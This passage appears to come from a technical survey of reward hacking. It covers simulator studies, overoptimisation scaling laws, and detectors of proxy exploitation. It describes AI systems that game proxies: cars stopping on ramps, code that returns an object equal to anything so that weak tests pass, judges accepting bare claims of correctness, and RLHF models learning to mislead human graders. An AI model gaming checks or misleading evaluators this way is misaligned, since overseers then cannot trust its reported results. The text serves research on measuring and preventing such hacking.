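In the best-known of these tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. A learned policy controls some of the cars by setting their acceleration, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward is higher for short commutes and gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of the cars. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly, while large networks stop their cars on the ramp.

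A hypothetical example shows how stopping a car on the ramp can increase a reward based on average speed. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a 10-kilometre stretch at 100 km/h and another car is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 90 km/h, and their journeys take 140 minutes in total. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 cars continue at 100 km/h, so the average speed across all 21 is about 95 km/h. Those 20 journeys take 120 minutes in total, so the total commute is longer than if the car had merged once it has waited 20 minutes. The total grows with every further minute of waiting, so the measured loss depends on when the simulation ends.

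Pan and colleagues show the returns in charts and the numbers of policies in tables. After leaving out ambiguous policies, one of the researchers labelled 7 of the 23 policies trained on average speed as problematic and the other 16 as acceptable. The labels compare policies with one another rather than with a fixed threshold. For each of the two misweighted traffic proxies, at least 70% of the policies were labelled problematic, although the researchers list one of those proxies as harmless.

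They used the labels to test whether a detector could find bad policies without access to the true reward. The detector uses the Hellinger distance to compare a policy's action probabilities with those of a small, trusted policy. Its score is the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. For the policies trained on average speed, a detector using the mean distance over an episode scored 55%, and one using the range (the largest distance minus the smallest) scored 71%. The range was also better in the COVID-19 task (88% against 60%), but the mean was better in a traffic bottleneck (89% against 74%). Distance from a trusted policy, at least when measured by actions, is therefore an unreliable substitute for a true return.

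A correlation check would not have ruled out most of the bad proxies. Pan and colleagues correlated proxy and true returns over 30 episodes, once early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but usually still high, even where the true reward had fallen. The correlation was negative only for the average-speed proxy in the merging task.

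### Two opposite true rewards for one patient

In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues use the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money, as the true reward. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger network's extra insulin still cost more than it saved, so its policy counts as misaligned even though it keeps the patient healthier.

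Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator but reverse the roles, so that health risk is the true reward and the proxy favours saving money on insulin. Each choice makes sense for someone, but a policy that counts as a failure in the first study could count as a success in the second. Precise measurements in a simulator cannot show which of the two rewards expresses what the patient wants.

### Hacking as a fall below a reference policy

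Laidlaw and colleagues start from the way designers choose proxies. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. The definition therefore begins with a *base policy*, such as human driving, and standardises each reward by its mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ under that policy:

$$Z(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma}.$$

Here $J$ is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into an average reward per step. A proxy is *r-correlated* if

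$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[Z_{\text{proxy}}\,Z_{\text{true}}\big] = r > 0,$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true return than the base policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. The second separates hacking from mediocre results. The proxy may be very wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches, and training tends to lead the agent into those situations. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so average speed passes the correlation test when the base policy imitates human drivers. Pan and colleagues, however, found a negative correlation in episodes from their own trained agents.

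A reward model learned from data can also pass this test. If its mean squared error under the base policy is at most $\epsilon$ times the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$.

### What a correlation can guarantee

Write $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ for a policy's gains over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

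$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is 0 if the visits are the same and grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation, the new policy spends 50% there, and both divide the rest of their time in the same proportions, $\chi^2$ is about 24.

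The proof begins by subtracting $r Z_{\text{true}}$ from $Z_{\text{proxy}}$, which leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. This remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in proxy return must come from the true reward.

By the same inequality, $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound is therefore positive only if the policy achieves a large enough share of the largest possible proxy gain for that amount of movement.

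| Correlation $r$ | Share of the greatest possible proxy gain needed | Largest true gain guaranteed when $\sqrt{\chi^2} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.63 |

For any given policy, the bound rises with $r$, because the penalty on movement outweighs the factor $1/r$. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the bound as decreasing in $r$, but the formula in their lemma increases. They also proved that, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there are environments where the bound can never exceed zero, even though some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards. In those environments, a designer who relied on the bound would avoid hacking only by staying with the base policy.

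Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and train the policy against the worst of them. In the same units, their bound is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

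With $r = 0.6$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and a proxy gain of 0.95, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, and the new one guarantees at least 0.32. Both bounds equal zero at a proxy gain of 0.8, so the new bound changes the size of the guarantee but not which policies have one. Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case returns than the earlier method in every environment they tried. Neither bound covers a policy that enters situations the base policy never visits.

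### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method. The agent maximises proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where the theory recommends a strength of $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. They tested it in these environments:

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Short average commute | Imitation of a human-driving model |
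| Pandemic | Public and economic health | The same, with political cost | Imitation of real and hand-written government strategies |
| Blood glucose | Low spending on insulin | Low health risk | Imitation of a standard insulin controller |
| Language model | Score from a small reward model | Score from a much larger reward model | Model fine-tuned on example answers |
| Tomato garden (grid world) | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes actually watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

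In the garden, a robot that stands in the sprinkler sees every tomato as watered.

The next table gives the median true return over five training runs, with traffic and glucose returns in thousands. The "action penalty" is a KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, the usual penalty for language models. The "visit penalty" is the new method. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalising visits is the same as penalising actions, so in that case the two methods differ only in which divergence they use.

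| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with action penalty | Proxy with visit penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

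Training on the proxy alone led to hacking in all five environments. The visit penalty kept the true return above the base policy's in all five, while the action penalty did not help in the glucose task and barely helped in the pandemic task. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step barely changes the actions, but over time it moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty on action differences cannot guarantee an improvement in general. This limitation may also help explain the uneven results of Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compare actions.

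The figures for the two penalties are somewhat flattering because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best of several strengths, which a designer outside a simulator could not do. In the traffic task, halving the best strength of the visit penalty gave a median of −1.35 but a standard deviation of 30 between runs, so reward hacking was severe in some runs. Halving it again gave −54 or worse.

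A stronger penalty isn't always safer. At $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}$, which is at least as large as the theoretically recommended value for any correlation, the median glucose return was −113.3, well below the base policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees an improvement only when the bound is positive. The researchers also had to estimate $\chi^2$ with a second neural network.

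For language models, the new penalty gave more consistent results than the usual one. A separate AI judge compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. With the new penalty, the trained models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. With the usual penalty, the median win rate was almost as high, at 51.5%, but one run won only 12%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a control on the "true" reward here because they found that a model could hack that too.

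The control in the tomato garden scored lower than the best policy trained on the proxy, 8.54 against 9.17.

### A threshold without a scale

Marklund and colleagues raise two objections to this definition. One is that researchers can choose the reference policy freely. In the tomato garden, the researchers added random actions to the base policy to leave room for improvement. If they had used the control run as the reference instead, the policy with the action penalty would have counted as hacking (6.33 against 8.54) rather than as an improvement (6.33 against 5.86).

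The other objection is that the definition uses a single reference value as a threshold, so it doesn't measure how far a policy falls below that value. In the glucose task, the definition puts the median policy with the action penalty, which is 0.8 below the base policy, in the same category as the policy trained on the proxy alone, which is 526.4 below. The 0.8 difference is far smaller than the variation between runs.

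The theorem partly answers this second objection because it measures gains and losses in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy. But that unit doesn't reflect how much a loss matters. If the true reward barely varies under the base policy, even a trivial loss looks very large in these units.

The control runs provide a second reference value. The next table shows how far each proxy-trained policy fell below the base policy, divided by the control's gain over the base policy.

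| Environment | Fall below the base policy | Fall divided by the control's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 55,100 | 41 |
| Pandemic | 17.3 | 1.8 |
| Blood glucose | 526,400 | 18 |
| Tomato garden | 3.5 | 1.3 |

Glucose has the largest raw fall, but traffic has the largest ratio, partly because imitated human driving was already close to the control, which makes the denominator small. The traffic ratio also depends on the length of the simulation. The ratio doesn't show whether a policy is worse than having no agent.

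### A gap that adds up exactly

In the cleaning grid world of Osei, the gap needs no statistical scale because it is a number of pieces of dirt, those that the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. If this number is the cost, and the proxy total is the change in the sensor's count over the episode, then

$$\text{proxy total} = \text{true total} + \text{cost total}.$$

The proof goes through what can happen to each piece. Osei lists the first three cases below, and the fourth adds nothing to any total.

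| What happens to a piece of dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot trained on the sensor alone had totals of 2 = 0 + 2. Osei trained a second robot with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, and its totals were 3 = 2 + 1, where the 1 is the cost. The second robot covered nothing, so that unit of cost must be a piece it picked up and never delivered. This contradicts the paper's statement that the final policy never abandoned a piece. The identity makes this kind of error easy to find, whereas a single average gap would not.

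Because the cost counts only visible events, the designers can penalise the gap during training without observing the true reward. If a hard limit kept the cost from exceeding $K$, the true total in every episode would be at least the proxy total minus $K$. Osei did not test a hard limit, and even $K = 0$ would not ensure useful work, since a robot that stands still has a proxy total, true total and cost of zero.

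It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed, because the second robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, the training program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true return fell back towards that of the first robot. This suggests that the penalty was not enough by itself. Both results come from one grid layout.

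The identity holds because the robot can carry only one piece at a time and the designer listed every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also switch the sensor off, the proxy could rise without any delivery or cost, and the identity would fail until someone added a term for it.

### Setting the figures side by side

The three studies use different indices:

| Study | Index | Compared with |
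|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Whether true reward falls, and whether it falls suddenly | Smaller agents |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | True return, in the task's own units | The base policy |
| Osei | Proxy total minus true total, in pieces of dirt | A gap of zero |

The result for Osei's first robot, which delivered nothing, depends on the measure and the reference policy. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, the robot is hacking if the reference is the hand-written honest policy, but not if the reference is a robot that stands still, because that robot also delivers nothing. The first robot's true return stayed near zero throughout training, so its drop height is about zero, while its signed gap is 2.

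Figures from two studies are hard to combine even when the studies share a simulator. The two studies reverse the glucose rewards, and Pan and colleagues' traffic reward includes acceleration, while the later study's does not. The pandemic task is the closest match, since both studies leave political cost out of the proxy and found that the true reward fell. But one measured the fall relative to smaller networks and the other relative to imitated government policy, so the studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

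## Results in language models trained on learned or automatic rewards

Researchers who study language models don't have the exact true reward that a simulator provides, so they rely on a stand-in, such as a larger model, a stricter set of tests or a list of correct answers. Their results depend on how good the stand-in is.

### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

The proxy is often a *reward model*, a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score $r$. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores to predict their choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

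$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

Designers can optimise against these scores either by reinforcement learning, which changes the model, or by *best-of-n*, which does not. Best-of-n generates $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger $n$ means more optimisation pressure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which one of three possible answers is a rare hack.

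| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C (the hack) | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the starting model, the proxy has a high correlation with acceptability, 0.88. But best-of-$n$ selects C whenever at least one of the $n$ answers is C, which happens with probability $1-0.98^n$.

| $n$ | Chance of selecting the hack | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
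|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Acceptability peaks at $n = 4$, and from $n = 19$ onward it is lower than with no selection. Between $n = 4$ and $n = 100$, the proxy rises by only 0.024 while acceptability falls by 0.38.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, researchers measure how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence:

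$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

A policy that samples only from the best 1% of the starting model's answers, keeping their relative probabilities, has a KL divergence from that model of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ if no two answers tie.

| $n$ | KL divergence | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
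| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. Researchers therefore often plot results against the square root of KL, $d$, which behaves more like a distance.

### The gold-reward curves of 2022

The fixed reward model that Gao and colleagues used in place of people had 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. On their scale, the starting policy has an average gold reward of 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. Two formulas fitted the results, the first for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning:

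$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The researchers found these formulas by trying different functional forms, not by deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, successfully predicted the gold reward up to $n = 60{,}000$.

To find the peak of the first curve, we set its slope to zero:

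$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^\star = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^\star) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

With illustrative coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. At $d = 8$ it is down to 8 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.6, a fall of 0.9 standard deviations, and at $d = 10$ the whole gain is gone. A distance of 5 means a KL divergence of 25, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach it. For the peak to come at $n = 1{,}000$, $\beta$ would have to be about a fifth of $\alpha$.

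By the same steps, the second curve peaks at $d^\star = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^\star$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak would be at a distance of about 8,100, so coefficients from one formula can't be used in the other. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when $d = 4.5$. This formula also fails near $d = 0$, where its slope approaches infinity.

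Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each unit of proxy reward gained by selection then brings half a unit of gold reward on average. This kind of error lowers $\alpha$, and the gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The gold reward falls only if its relation to the proxy changes, for instance when longer answers were better in the proxy's training data but stop being better at lengths outside that data. The researchers attribute most of $\beta$ to such changes. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the peak can be predicted for proxies of other sizes.

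KL is useful for comparing policies only within one optimization method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same amount of overoptimization. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. In these experiments, a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward at any given KL, so it acted like early stopping.

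### What later work keeps and what it changes

The formula for reinforcement learning also applies to direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward for these methods and found that the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

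Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh preferences and retraining the reward model during training. Splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages should add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward, so each extra stage helps less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this kind of retraining with a gold model and found that overoptimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

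*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* replaces the square root of KL with an exact formula. If a policy $\pi$ is the best possible one under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, its gain in the reward it was trained on is

$$\lambda\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

The paper describes this as disproving the square-root rule, but the exact formula and the rule agree when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Both divergences then equal $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma^2/\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. The exact formula matters when rewards are distributed differently. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms stayed well below it.

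The paper also shows how a weaker penalty magnifies the proxy's mistakes. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the proxy overrates an answer by 0.1, the answer's odds rise by 11% when $\lambda = 1$, but by a factor of 148 when $\lambda = 0.02$.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, gold rewards follow a bell curve, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that a policy with a KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons to learn from cannot gain more than

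$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt, and the best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. If $M$ is 300,000 and $p$ is 0.001, about 600 answers are relevant, and the logarithm of 600 is 6.4. Raising the KL budget beyond 6.4 therefore cannot lift the limit above 3.6 standard deviations, and doubling the data would lift it only to 3.8. The bound has the same square-root rise as the earlier curves and limits how high the peak can be, but it cannot predict a drop height because it flattens instead of turning down.

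To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the amount of training data, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gold reward under best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. The square root fitted the larger proxies better, at least with noiseless labels. The results support slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact formula. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. They did not test human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

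A reward model's rate of agreement with held-out preferences is not a reliable substitute for these curves. In the three-answer example, the proxy correctly ranks 92% of the pairs in which the answers differ, and the hack still wins. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar problem with AI judges that compare short stories. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained better policies. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate than judges that answered at once, yet the policies they trained had a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. Those policies' ratings also fell further from peak to end, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. On the usual Elo scale, leads of 130 and 60 points correspond to winning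 about 68% and 59% of comparisons.

### Four indices in one legal experiment

In their legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk used a proxy that rewarded citations, jargon and length, and measured several indices on the same run. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 0.43, while a "Confidence Theater Score" for how lawyerly an answer looks rose from 0.84 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tracked the regret gap and the rolling correlation between proxy and true reward.

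The damage began early. The researchers tested three checkpoints from the first tenth of training on a smaller set of 84 questions:

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Lawyerly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 30 | −0.34 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 45 | −0.09 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

With 84 questions, the fall in accuracy at step 30 could be chance, but the fall at step 45 probably isn't. The regret gap could not have served as a warning by step 45, because its conversion factor comes from roughly the first 48 steps. Accuracy had dropped by a third before those steps ended.

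The rolling correlation gave the earliest warning. It stayed close to zero throughout the run, so a designer could have seen that the proxy was unrelated to correct answers before the model got worse. It did not show when the decline happened, because it showed no lasting change. Each value was computed from only 128 outputs, so chance typically moves it by about 0.09, and its dips below zero mean little.

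The lawyerly score rose at every checkpoint, but it mostly measures length. With the researchers' settings, one more citation raises it about as much as 1.6 more words. Before training, the model answered one question with just "Answer: Yes", which was correct and scored 0.445. The score started so close to its maximum that it had little room to rise as the answers became more extreme. A fourth index, the share of citations in a plausible format, averaged 0.107 after training. This average is low because answers without any citation count as 0, so it isn't evidence of invented cases. All 12 case names the researchers extracted after training passed the format check, although some may not exist.

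Accuracy is the most useful of these measures, but its fall partly reflects the 256-token limit, which cut off many answers before the verdict. The trained model answered roughly 35 questions and got 66% of them right. A longer limit might restore many of the missing answers, but Sahoo and Shenk did not test this. They also trained only one model with one random seed.

The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007, far below the values Gao and colleagues studied. But training software often reports KL per token, and if 0.007 is a per-token value, the total over a 140-token answer would be about 1. KL values from two studies are comparable only if both studies calculate KL the same way.

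### Forecasting hacks from probes of the model

These indices all measure outputs, whereas *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME) examines whether the model has learned what it needs to know to exploit the proxy. The main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set, and the true reward was the share it passed in a complete set. The incomplete set had three loopholes. One let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

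A program counts as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the proxy tests and less than 10% of the complete tests. This definition is strict, since it excludes a program that exploits a loophole but also passes 15% of the complete tests. Sustained hacking begins at the first of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 25%.

To compute the warning score, the researchers showed each checkpoint the same set of hacked programs and asked whether each program solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether it could pass while failing the task. Two other AI models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The score is the share of programs for which all three grades are at least 4.

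| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 0.49 | about 100 |
| Warning score passes 0.35 | about 124 |
| Hack rate reaches 25% and stays there | about 164 |

The warning score therefore passed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Hacking was about 20 steps away when the score was 0.55, and more than 60 steps away when it was 0.15. However, the pass rate on the complete tests, which fell from 0.49 to 0.12, started falling before the warning score passed its threshold, so a designer who ran those tests at every checkpoint would have seen the problem sooner. The score is more useful when measuring the true reward continually is impractical, although the true reward must still be measured once to identify the hacked programs for the questions.

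The table groups 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current hack rate and warning score, and gives each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low warning score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 independent runs would. The 0.35 threshold is also descriptive, since the researchers did not set it in advance and test it on new runs.

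A second experiment showed that a low hack rate can be misleading. At step 180, with the hack rate at 40%, the researchers switched a copy of the model to the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its warning score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed proxy after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

A high score does not prove bad behaviour, since a good code reviewer also recognises weak tests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored higher than the main model (0.82 against 0.78) but had a lower final hack rate (48% against 65%). The score is therefore better suited to following one model through training than to ranking different models. All the evidence comes from coding tasks with loopholes the researchers knew about.

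*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) looks for warning signs in the judge instead of the model. Before any training, it submits strings that contain no real answer, such as a bare claim of correctness in a foreign language, and measures how often the judge accepts them. The judge runs with the same settings it will have when it provides the reward.

### How far to trust a gold model

Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture. However, a gold model's scores are more consistent than human judgments, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out, so the imitation leaves out some of the difficulty.

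The larger problem is that the gold model also makes errors. The proxy's total error is its departure from the gold model plus the gold model's departure from what people want, and gold-reward curves measure only the first part. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and add that reward models may make similar mistakes. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, padding raises both scores, so the drop height is zero even though the answers get worse.

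Comparing trends instead of levels removes a judge's fixed bias, which is why Yang and colleagues rely on it. But training moves a policy towards unusual answers, and the judge's bias may change as this happens. The language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues gives reason for caution, because they found that a model could hack even their much larger reward model.

Raychev and colleagues are the most candid about the limits of their gold model. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but they did not check its agreement on stories from the trained policies. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint that the gold model rated highest opened with the same line. They also had a different AI judge compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. In 42 of 80 cases, it preferred the story from the kind of policy that the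 gold model favoured, which is consistent with chance.

Human graders can miss the gap between a proxy reward and the intended objective. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models on learned rewards and had people judge the answers. Approval rose by 6.0% and 9.4% in two question-answering settings and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely improved. The training would therefore have looked successful if human approval had been the gold reward. Correctness did improve when the researchers trained on the true reward instead, so the training method was not the cause of the problem.

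Wrong output that looks good is less likely to score well against an answer key or a complete test suite than with a gold model, so the falls in the legal and coding experiments are more convincing than a fall in a gold model's score. However, answer keys and test suites cover less of what people want. For example, a correct "Yes" would get full marks under the legal key even if it followed invented case law.

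## What a single number hides and what to report beside it

Even if the true score were exact, a single index computed from it could mislead. The table gives normalised true returns for three invented household robots. Robot A is from the running example. A home with no robot scores 0.40.

| Robot | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (end) | Drop height | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
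| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 |

Robots A and B have the same drop height, but B ends above the no-robot value and A ends below it. Robots A and C have the same regret, but A's designers can deploy the good robot from checkpoint 3. C was never good, so its designers need a better proxy or better training. Publishing the whole curve, with the reference values marked, is enough to tell the three apart.

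### A correlation depends on the stretch it covers

For robot A, the correlation between proxy and true return is exactly +1 up to the peak in true return and −0.995 from the peak onwards. Over all five checkpoints it is +0.23, which suggests a weak but usable proxy and hides the reversal. The overall correlation is also slow to show the decline. Over the first four checkpoints it was still +0.77, although the true return had already fallen by a quarter since checkpoint 3.

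Designers can avoid this by computing the correlation over a recent window, as Sahoo and Shenk did, and stating the window. The same caution applies to correlations over states and actions. In the environments Laidlaw and colleagues studied, these correlations were positive under the base policy but no longer held after training on the proxy.

### Ordinary behaviour and extreme scores

A high correlation across ordinary options says little about the few options with the highest scores, which are the ones that optimisation selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple model. Each option has a goal value $G$ and a measured value

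$$M = G + \xi,$$

where the error $\xi$ is independent of $G$. The designer keeps only the fraction $\alpha$ of options with the highest measured values. Among the options that remain, $M$ and $G$ are uncorrelated in the weak form of Goodhart's law and negatively correlated in the strong form.

Which of the two applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To pass a threshold $m$, an option with goal value 1 needs an error of at least $m-1$, while an option with goal value 0 needs an error of at least $m$. The table shows how many times more likely the option with goal value 1 is to pass.

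| Threshold $m$ | Exponential error with mean 0.1 | Power-law error, $P(\xi \ge x) \propto x^{-2.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 22,000 | 1.09 |

With exponential errors, raising the threshold doesn't change the advantage of good options. In this weak form, the average goal value levels off at about 0.90, and further selection neither raises nor lowers it. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears, and the average goal value falls back towards 0.5, its value before any selection.

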